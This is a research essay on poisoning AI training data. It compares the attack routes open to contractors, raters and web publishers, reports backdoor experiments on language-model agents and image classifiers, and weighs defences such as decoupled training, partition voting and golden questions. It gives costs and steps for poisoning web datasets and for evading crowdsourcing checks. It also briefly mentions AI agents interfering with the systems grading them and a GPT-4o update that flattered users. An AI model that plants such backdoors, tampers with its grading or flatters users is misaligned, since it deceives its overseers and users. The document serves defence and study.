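An attacker usually needs a contract or a company login to corrupt preference labels, but anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for later training stages as "usually privately curated and safe". If that is right, a developer who replaces labels with unlabelled data is replacing data that few outsiders can reach with data that anyone can add to. But some labels come from the public, and developers who use labels also train on web text.

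### Contractors and data vendors

If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had split its 33,000 comparison prompts equally, each would have handled about 825, well above the 212 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a reward model. A dishonest contractor may therefore have enough access for some attacks through their assigned work alone.

Labelling has since become a large business. Mercor hires contractors to give feedback for AI training, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). The company says it handles more than $2 million in payments a day, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. In a workforce that large, each person controls a small share of the labels. The vendor also knows who its contractors are, because it pays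 them, and it may watch them work. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit allege that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and shares the data with clients, though Mercor disputes the claims.

In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor's data from outside. They used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to language models. Those versions were available for only about 40 minutes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attackers may have learned how leading companies train their models.

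These reports describe theft, and someone who can read a vendor's files can't necessarily change the labels in them. Reading them could still help an attacker, because the most efficient attacks on DPO and on reward models require the whole dataset. A thief might get all of it, which an ordinary contractor never sees.

Careless contractors can also harm a reward model without intending to. Wu's experiments showed that a contractor who clicks at random does fairly little harm. A shortcut that many contractors share, such as always choosing the longer answer, would do more damage because they would all make the same errors.

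There is little evidence on deliberate infiltration. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could get hired as contractors, but note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

The publisher of a public preference dataset has more power than any contractor, because the publisher controls the prompts, the answers and the labels. An outsider would have to either persuade developers to use a new dataset or contribute to one that accepts votes from the public. Label-free training only partly closes this route, because a developer may delete the labels and still train on the publisher's prompts and answers.

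### Ratings from users

Anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's answers, so user ratings are probably the easiest labels to reach. But the model writes those answers, which limits what an attacker can reward. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this with prompts that ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the false one.

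They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker, using KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. One false claim was about an invented animal. When the model had to choose between the true and false statements, it picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, which means the attack had made it unsure, since there were only two options. When the attacker's prompts also contained the question, the figure rose to 65%, so the model leaned towards the falsehood.

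The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The claim about the animal appeared in 16% of answers only after the attacker supplied half of a set of 10,000 examples. Encouraging insecure code worked better, and the insecure pattern appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. With DPO, they report only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These results hardly support their description of the two methods as comparable.

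Limiting how much each user can contribute may not be enough. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT would have let one person supply all 100. However, commercial developers may filter ratings in ways these experiments did not include.

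Ratings can also change a commercial model when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

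OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with a small group of users had gone well. That trial measured success partly by the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

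The episode shows that ratings can change a widely used model's behaviour when many people favour the same kind of response. An attacker's ratings would have to outweigh those of honest users, which should be hard for a general trait such as flattery and easier for a subject that few others ask about.

### What part of the web can an attacker reach?

Web data has no comparable gatekeeper. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out what it would cost to get chosen material into well-known datasets. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names later expire, and whoever buys one can replace the images on it, though not the captions.

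At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the captioned images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases.

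Their other route goes through Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of all its articles. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a copy keeps whatever was in the article when the copy was made. By timing edits well, an attacker could get changes into the copies of an estimated 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores account bans and limits on editing, which would probably reduce it a lot. Wikipedia is also a small part of modern training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in a recent corpus, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.004% of those documents.

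Some of these weaknesses now have partial fixes. Six of the image datasets publish digital fingerprints, which let a download tool reject any image that has changed. However, the tool also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from an older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no website and posts comments on other people's. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. When the researchers inserted poisoned comments into copies of such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives

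0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

so an attacker could reach about 0.13% of the archive's pages. To get 250 documents into the training data, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of these have no comment section, so the number of comments actually posted would be only about 6,300. A real campaign would probably need more, because some sites require a login or block automated posts, and Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters.

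In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. Since then, some website owners who object to AI training have begun sending crawlers endless generated pages or subtly wrong text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a cleaned pretraining dataset (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). They also checked code samples from one service that generates this material, and two thirds contained errors. Even so, 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code, because the filters mainly check format. They did not measure any effect on a model, and a few hundred faulty documents among billions of ordinary ones probably have very little effect.

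### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Whether such small amounts matter depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. For example, 250 documents are 0.025% of a dataset of a million documents. If a backdoor needed that share, an attacker would have to place 250,000 documents in a dataset of a billion. If it needs a fixed number, 250 are enough for either dataset, and the larger one gives the attacker more places to put them.

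Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor can stay nearly fixed as models and their training data grow. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

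The likely reason, as with rare phrases in preference data, is that clean examples almost never contain the trigger, no matter how many there are. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Attacks that make a model worse at everything behave differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, roughly followed

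Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 0.5, spreading the same poisoned documents through a corpus 1,000 times larger would reduce the damage by a factor of about 32. The faulty code that Zhang and colleagues found should therefore matter less as training sets grow, while a backdoor might not.

The fixed-count pattern also appears in later training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Hillel and colleagues found a similar pattern with ratings. Comparing only poisoning rates therefore exaggerates how much easier it is to attack web text. The rates differ by a factor of about 30,000 (0.00016% for web text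 and 5% for RLHF), but the counts differ by a factor of about 8 (250 documents and 2,100 comparisons). Even the counts are only loosely comparable, since the web-text attack produced gibberish and the RLHF attack produced harmful answers.

### Does the poison survive later training?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model that operates a computer download and run the attacker's code. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data for fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

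The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all these stages. An attack on a prompt counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of pretraining text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of file path that could occur on the victim's computer | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| A rare string that the attacker must insert | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
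| A rare string that the attacker must insert | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The last row comes from a single training run. It used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish, yet the backdoor barely worked. The file-path trigger was far more effective, but Hu and colleagues did not test it with fewer documents. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker would have to post over 12 million comments to get 500,000 documents into the training data. An attacker with many websites might manage it more easily.

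Success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different attack, which planted a preference for one company over its competitor and used no trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after instruction tuning on clean examples. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the rise was 19.0 points before tuning and 2.6 after it. Clean training may weaken a general preference more than a triggered behaviour because it changes the model's ordinary answers but never includes the trigger. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for commercial ones.

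### Labelled systems train on the web too

Poisoned web pages add little to the backdoor risk of label-free oversight, because developers who use preference labels start from models pretrained on the same web text, and honest labellers can't correct a behaviour they never see. Hu and colleagues' training included DPO on human preference labels from HH-RLHF, and their file-path attack succeeded 92.0% of the time before DPO and 91.3% after.

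The objection is less convincing for planted opinions. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, clean training removed most of the planted preference, but a method such as ICM takes its labels from the pretrained model, before any such training. The researchers measured the preference by checking which of two statements the model assigned a higher probability, and ICM also uses the model's probabilities to choose labels. When poison made up only 0.001% of the text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5%.

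If a developer used that model to decide which answers are better, its labels might pass the same bias to the reward model. Later training could then reinforce the preference instead of weakening it. Human labellers would judge independently unless they had read the same comments. Graf and colleagues did not train a model on labels produced this way, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Pretraining text and users' prompts are therefore entry points that both kinds of oversight share, though without labels they can also shape the reward.

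Label-free oversight also adds entry points, such as a judge model's training data and the code that extracts answers and checks for contradictions. The attack on LiteLLM shows how an outsider could tamper with that code if developers import it from a widely trusted library. Labelled pipelines import software too, so the new risk comes only from code that helps decide what earns a reward.

In return, a developer can shut out dishonest contractors and malicious raters, but only by removing human labels from every stage. A mixed system such as the one in *Constitutional AI*, which kept crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness, is exposed to anyone who can corrupt either those labels or the model that replaces the rest.

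## Which attacks does taking labels away stop?

A dishonest labeller cannot influence an encoder that never uses labels, but most systems still need labels somewhere, so the benefit depends on how much of the task the label-free part can do. The best evidence again comes from image models. Researchers have measured what happens when only part of a system uses labels, and in some cases have proved how many false labels the system can tolerate.

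### Finding flipped labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image model by changing only its training labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced an attack called FLIP, which chooses the label changes so that a network trained on them behaves like one trained on pictures with the trigger. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 by flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 labels, or 3%. The network then classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only about three points. The attack's success depends on the trigger, though. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner, Dey and Islam got 32%, while the original paper had reported 99.9%.

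One simple defence compares each picture's label with the labels of the 20 pictures that a network represents most similarly. Dey and Islam tested it on a version of the attack that relabels dogs as cats, using features from three networks. The score is the chance that the check rates a random relabelled picture as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the features | Score |
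|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public encoder that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The check nearly fails in the first row because the network learned to fit the false labels, so it represents the mislabelled dogs as cats. The last row is only a control, since a developer who had correct labels would not need the check. Its result suggests that labels harm the features only when the labels are false.

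Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious examples and retrained the network. With the public encoder's features and a related check, deleting 6% of the data removed the truck-to-deer backdoor completely. SPECTRE, an established defence that uses features from the poisoned network, also stopped the attack but deleted 20% of every class. On three harder pairs of classes, including dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived the new check. This kind of check was also the first to fail when the attacker knew which defence to expect and chose the flips to suit. The developer also has to trust whoever trained the public encoder.

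### Learning features before reading labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, built the same separation into training itself. Their method has three stages:

1. An encoder learns from all the pictures without labels, using SimCLR.
2. The encoder stays fixed while a simple classifier learns from its features and all the labels, including the false ones. The method then keeps the labels of the half of the data that the classifier fits best.
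3. The method discards the other labels and trains the whole network with semi-supervised learning.

In ordinary training, a network learns to link the trigger to the false label, and pictures with the trigger form their own cluster. An encoder trained without labels places a picture of a dog with a small trigger patch among the other dogs, because it still looks mostly like a dog. The classifier then can't easily fit a false label such as "cat" to that picture.

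The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data, or 2.5% in the attack that leaves the labels correct. The third column shows results when an ordinary encoder replaces the label-free one and the rest of the method stays the same. The fourth shows results when the method uses the label-free encoder but stops after training the classifier.

| Trigger | No defence | Ordinary encoder, all other steps | Label-free encoder and classifier only | Full method |
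|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Faint second image | 98.3% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Slight warping | 98.6% | 98.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Small patch, correct labels | 99.2% | 98.5% | 5.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the protection came from learning the features without labels. The last stage mainly restored accuracy, which was about 82% with the classifier alone, 91% to 92% with the full method and 94% to 95% with no defence. On a subset of ImageNet, the full method cut attack success from over 90% to below 0.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

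Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. They designed a trigger to make poisoned pictures cluster together even without labels, and let it cover the whole picture. It worked 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% of the time against the defence. They think it failed because they designed it on their own copy of the encoder, which started from different random weights than the defender's.

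Later tests give conflicting results on how reliable the defence is. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports that it kept the success rates of six attacks below 2% on CIFAR-10. That paper proposes a competing method, so its researchers had no reason to favour this one. The defence also stopped the attack in *LADDER* (2024), which had evaded several older defences. But in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), Zhao and Wressnegger tested the defence against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a similar network, and four succeeded 83% to 100% of the time and the other two about 15%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, all six succeeded every time.

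The reason for the disagreement isn't clear. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the data in most of their attacks, twice as much as Huang and colleagues did in their main tests, but Huang and colleagues reported that the method still worked at 20%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method kept the labels for half of the data, and that half included over 95% of the poisoned pictures. The classifier evidently fit the false labels easily, so the label-free features must still have contained the trigger. An encoder trained without labels can't link a trigger to a false label, but if its features preserve the trigger, a classifier trained on them with labels can still learn that link.

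Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence uses labels throughout. It deliberately trains a model to learn the backdoor, then uses that model to find the poisoned pictures. This kept every attack's success rate below 2%. The defence took about an hour on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 hours for decoupled training. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a way to shorten the last stage of decoupled training from 190 passes over the data to 25.

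None of these later attacks targeted decoupled training specifically, and there seems to be no published attack designed to defeat it that succeeded. An obvious approach would be to poison the pictures so that the encoder learns the backdoor. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible, and *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) made it more effective. The poisoned pictures could carry correct labels, so the second stage would be unlikely to discard them. A labeller who can't alter pictures could not carry out this attack.

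### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a guarantee that holds for any attack up to a certain size, including attacks not yet known. The defence splits the training data into k separate parts and trains one classifier on each. Every classifier then votes on each new picture, and the most common answer wins. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so an attacker who changes one example can't affect where the others go.

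If the attacker adds or removes one example, only one part changes, and so does at most one vote. The worst the attacker can do with that vote is to move it from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂ and the attacker can reach ρ parts, the result is therefore safe when

n₁ − n₂ > 2ρ

Suppose 250 classifiers vote and the result is 150 for "dog", 90 for "cat" and 10 for other classes. The lead is 60, so an attack that reaches 29 parts cannot change the answer, but an attack on 30 could produce a tie at 120. The guarantee assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a classifier, so it holds however clever the attack is.

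More parts allow a larger lead, but each classifier then has less data to learn from. If the attacker can only flip labels, the classifiers can avoid this problem by sharing an encoder trained on every picture without labels. Each classifier then needs only the labels in its own part. The table gives Levine and Feizi's best results for both kinds of attacker. Its last column is the number of changes that at least half of the test pictures are guaranteed to withstand.

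| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Add or remove examples | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Handwritten digits | Flip labels | 3,000 | 58% | 94% | 645 |
| Traffic signs | Add or remove examples | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | Flip labels | 400 | 84% | 96% | 176 |
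| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove examples | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 76% | 89% | 392 |

The difference is even larger when an attacker alters existing pictures, because each alteration counts as removing one example and adding another. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers 4 altered pictures, compared with 392 flipped labels.

The two guarantees are close for handwritten digits because a classifier can learn something useful from 20 digits alone. CIFAR-10 pictures are more varied. With 1,000 parts, each classifier gets about 50 labeled pictures and is right only 23% of the time if it learns from those alone, compared with 76% if it also uses shared features.

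These results are the strongest evidence that label-free learning can shrink the attack surface, but they cover only attackers who flip labels. Levine and Feizi assume that the pictures are trustworthy in such attacks. Sharing one encoder among all the classifiers makes false labels much less dangerous, but an attacker who could alter even one picture might affect the encoder and through it every vote, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

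The guarantee is also fairly small. On CIFAR-10, 392 flips are 0.8% of the labels, whereas FLIP used 3%. The vote might well withstand FLIP, but the proof doesn't cover that many flips.

Other researchers have since improved the method. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes, which uses more of what each classifier has learned. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels it takes to change each vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. For very wide networks, this gives stronger guarantees with far fewer parts.

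*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples for a task, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The conjecture would also explain why label-free features help against false labels, since they reduce the number of labels a classifier needs.

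### Voting on what a language model writes

Language models are harder to protect this way because each word depends on the words before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have many models vote on each token. They distinguish preventing any change to the text from preventing a particular harmful change, which is often much easier.

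Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, and 50 choose "water", 40 choose "soap" and 10 choose "ammonia". An attacker who controls five of the "water" models can switch their votes to "soap" and produce a tie for first place. To make "ammonia" win, the attacker has to control 24 models and take votes from both other words, until "ammonia" has 34 votes and the others have 33 each. A developer worried only about "ammonia" therefore has a guarantee that holds against many more compromised models.

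In tests with real backdoor attacks, splitting and voting cut the attacks' success rate from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. Ghitu and Wicker also obtained guarantees for models trained on preference data, covering up to eight tokens at a time. The guarantees were weaker for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. The main obstacle is the computation required, because every model in the vote has to run whenever the system generates text. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

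Voting may suit reward models better, since a reward model only has to choose between two answers. A developer could train a separate reward model on each contractor's labels, so that a dishonest contractor would control only one vote however many labels they falsified. With 40 contractors, one dishonest contractor could not overturn a lead of more than two votes. Each reward model would have few labels to learn from, but all 40 could start from the same pretrained language model. An attacker who had poisoned the pretraining text might then influence all of them, as with the shared image encoder.

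### Malicious examples and random errors

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a 1993 paper by Kearns and Li, also proves a limit on how well any learning method can do against an attacker who supplies whole examples. In their model, each training example is honest with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an attacker with unlimited computing power chooses both the input and its label.

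Suppose two possible rules for sorting pictures disagree about only one kind of picture, which makes up a share ε of the honest data. The correct label for it is A. Honest examples of this kind, labelled A, arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε. The attacker uses every opportunity to add the same kind of picture labelled B, at a rate of η. The learner can't tell which rule is right if the two labels appear equally often, which happens when

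(1 − η)ε = η, or ε = η / (1 − η)

If the correct label were B, the attacker could add pictures labelled A and the data would look exactly the same. So no learner can guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η), where η is the share of examples the attacker controls. This limit is about 5.3% when η is 5%, and 25% when η is 20%.

Random label errors are far less harmful. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, the correct label outnumbers the wrong one by 60 to 40 for every kind of picture, so a learner with enough data can find the right rule. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy as long as the rate of random errors is clearly below 50%.

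The label result describes accidental errors and the data result describes an attack, so comparing them doesn't show that labels can withstand far more corruption than data can. Someone who flips labels deliberately can concentrate the errors where they do the most damage, as Rando and Tramèr did with their trigger.

The bound doesn't cover backdoors either, because it concerns the average error on ordinary data, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

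### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can remove the judge altogether. He and colleagues describe rewards that a program can verify as central to recent progress in reasoning. The program might check whether an answer to a maths problem matches the correct one, or whether code runs successfully. Matching answers still requires an answer key, but some tasks don't need one because checking a solution is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. In an early experiment with rewards based on this difference, He and colleagues saw steady improvement without the collapse that intrinsic rewards cause.

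A checker of this kind uses no human judgments or preference data that an attacker could corrupt. Its protection depends on what it checks. A compiler only confirms that a program follows the rules of the language, so it would accept a program that does the wrong thing. Tests run the program, but only on the inputs someone thought to include. If a backdoor affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical argument, and a proof about a program can cover every possible input.

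The proof covers only what the specification states, however. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and requires a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An attacker who can edit the specification could remove that condition, and every proof would still pass. Similarly, a mathematical theorem with contradictory assumptions can have a valid proof and still be uninformative.

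Checking formal problem statements matters more as AI systems take on harder problems. In 2026 they solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and proof checkers such as Lean confirmed many of the proofs. Readers don't have to trust each step of such a proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. An incorrect formal statement could mislead everyone who relies on the result, much as a corrupted rubric affects every label.

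Tests and answer keys are easier to corrupt, because there are usually many of them and few people read them all. Weak tests can do harm even without an attacker, as the two easy ones in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming task did. Some answer keys come from the web. A project described by He and colleagues turns questions and answers from sources such as Common Crawl into multiple-choice problems that a program can mark without human annotation. Anyone who publishes a wrong answer online could corrupt part of the key if that answer gets through the project's filters.

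Whoever controls the computer that runs the check can also change the result without touching the specification or the tests. The model in training may be a threat too, since developers reported in 2026 that AI agents had interfered with the systems grading them. A developer can reduce this risk by running the checker on a separate machine that the model can't write to. For a proof, a second checker written by other people can confirm the result with little extra work.

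Even a checker that no one could corrupt would not remove a pretraining backdoor like Hu and colleagues' if the trigger never appeared during later training. Many qualities that preference labels measure also have no formal specification. A program can check whether a proof is valid or a list is sorted, but developers still need people, or a model that imitates their judgement, to decide whether advice to a distressed user is kind or harmful.

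## Is corruption easier to notice and undo with labels or without them?

Neither voting nor program checks stop every attack, so developers also need to find corruption that gets through and repair the damage. This is easier with preference labels, because each one comes from a particular person. If the vendor records who wrote which label, a developer who catches a dishonest annotator can find all of that person's labels, have someone else redo them and retrain the reward model. For one of InstructGPT's 40 contractors, that would have meant redoing about 825 prompts. Poisoned web text is harder to trace, and removing its effects may require repeating pretraining.

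### Questions with known answers

Developers can catch bad annotators by mixing in golden questions, whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. An instruction to pick the first option has a clear answer, but annotators recognise it at once. The researchers instead had a reward model rate many comparisons and kept those where it was most confident. On most of the six public datasets they used, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched the human labels over 90% of the time.

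They then tested 90 annotators. Those who answered all the golden questions correctly did better on the other questions than those who missed at least one. This gap was wider than with obvious instructions.

The researchers recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from estimation tasks that the number of golden questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. By that rule, an annotator with 825 comparisons would get about 29.

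Annotators adjust their effort to the number of questions, which limits the benefit of adding more. Suppose they earn a bonus for getting at least 80% right. With ten questions, someone who usually gets 90% right could still fail by bad luck, so they have reason to be careful. With a thousand, someone who usually gets 83% right is almost certain to pass and has little reason to try harder. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' economic model, the randomness in who passes therefore shrinks only slightly faster than 1/√n as the number of questions n grows, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort stayed the same.

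These checks are meant to catch people who want to save effort, and a patient attacker can pass them. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who answer some questions correctly to look reliable and lie about their targets. Some systems collect several answers to each question and give reliable annotators more weight, so this tactic can give attackers extra influence. A standard weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 for an honest annotator with 80% accuracy and 3.89 for an attacker who answers 98% of questions correctly. The attacker then outvotes two honest annotators, who would have won a simple majority vote.

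Annotators can also work together to identify the golden questions. Good ones are expensive to write, so developers reuse them, and more people see each one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) built a tool that pools what a group of workers has seen and flags questions that recur unusually often. Suppose 40 colluding annotators each get 10 golden questions from a pool of 50, while every ordinary comparison goes to one person. Each golden question then appears eight times on average, compared with once for each ordinary one.

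In Checco and colleagues' tests, workers with the tool spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so their work improved overall. An attacker could use the same information to answer golden questions honestly and lie elsewhere. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, a shorter account of the attack, describes the most common countermeasures as ineffective in practice. Sending many ordinary comparisons to several people would hide the golden questions better, but the developer would have to pay for the extra labels.

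Golden questions can't catch Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger, so no golden question contains it. Sorting the prompts by author would work better. If one contractor wrote all 212 comparisons that corrupted their reward model, those would be about a quarter of that contractor's 825, and ten of the contractor's prompts would usually include two or three with the same odd ending.

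### Checking answers that have no right answer

Many comparisons are close calls, so a developer can't treat every disagreement with an expert as a mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much this weakens expert checks. Suppose an attentive annotator would pick answer A with probability p and an expert would pick it with probability q. The annotator pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and guesses the rest. The two then agree with probability

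½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

If an expert and a fully attentive annotator would each pick A 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of such comparisons, while a guesser agrees with the expert on 50%. If they would each pick A only 60% of the time, the figures are 52% and 50%, so comparing labels with the expert's barely distinguishes the attentive annotator from the guesser. On three of four real preference datasets, an expert would have to recheck 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under ideal conditions. The researchers point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

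One proposed way to detect guessing is to give annotators some comparisons twice. Someone who guesses repeats the same answer half the time, while an attentive annotator nearly always does, even when the choice is close. But this check works only if annotators mean well. It would miss someone who always prefers the answer that praises a certain company, because that person's answers are consistent.

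Developers can also use training methods that tolerate bad labels, such as by filtering out suspicious pairs or changing the loss. One such method, label smoothing, might treat each label as only 90% likely to be right. In the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit to a single comparison then scores the preferred answer log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above the other, instead of widening the gap indefinitely. This limits the harm from a stray error, but if every label on prompts with a trigger is false, the harmful answer still gets its lead of 2.2. There is little evidence on how such methods cope with deliberate attacks, apart from Fu and colleagues' tests, in which the DPO variant hardly helped.

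### Do poisoned examples stand apart?

A developer can also search the model's activations for signs of poisoned data without knowing which labels are correct. In a network with a backdoor, the activations for pictures with the trigger tend to form their own cluster. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tests four defences that rely on this separation. Each defence trains a network on the suspect data, sorts the activations by label and checks whether any label's activations form two groups instead of one.

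The table shows the share of poisoned pictures that each defence removed from CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled pictures per attack. The last column covers two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to avoid separation.

| Defence | How it examines each class | Six earlier attacks | Two adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Removes pictures furthest along the direction of greatest variation | 54–98% | 10–13% |
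| Activation clustering | Splits the class into two clusters and looks for a suspicious one | 0–100% | 0% |
| SCAn | Tests whether two groups fit the class better than one | 0–100% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | Uses robust statistics to estimate how clean pictures vary, then looks for outliers | 96–100% | 0–7% |

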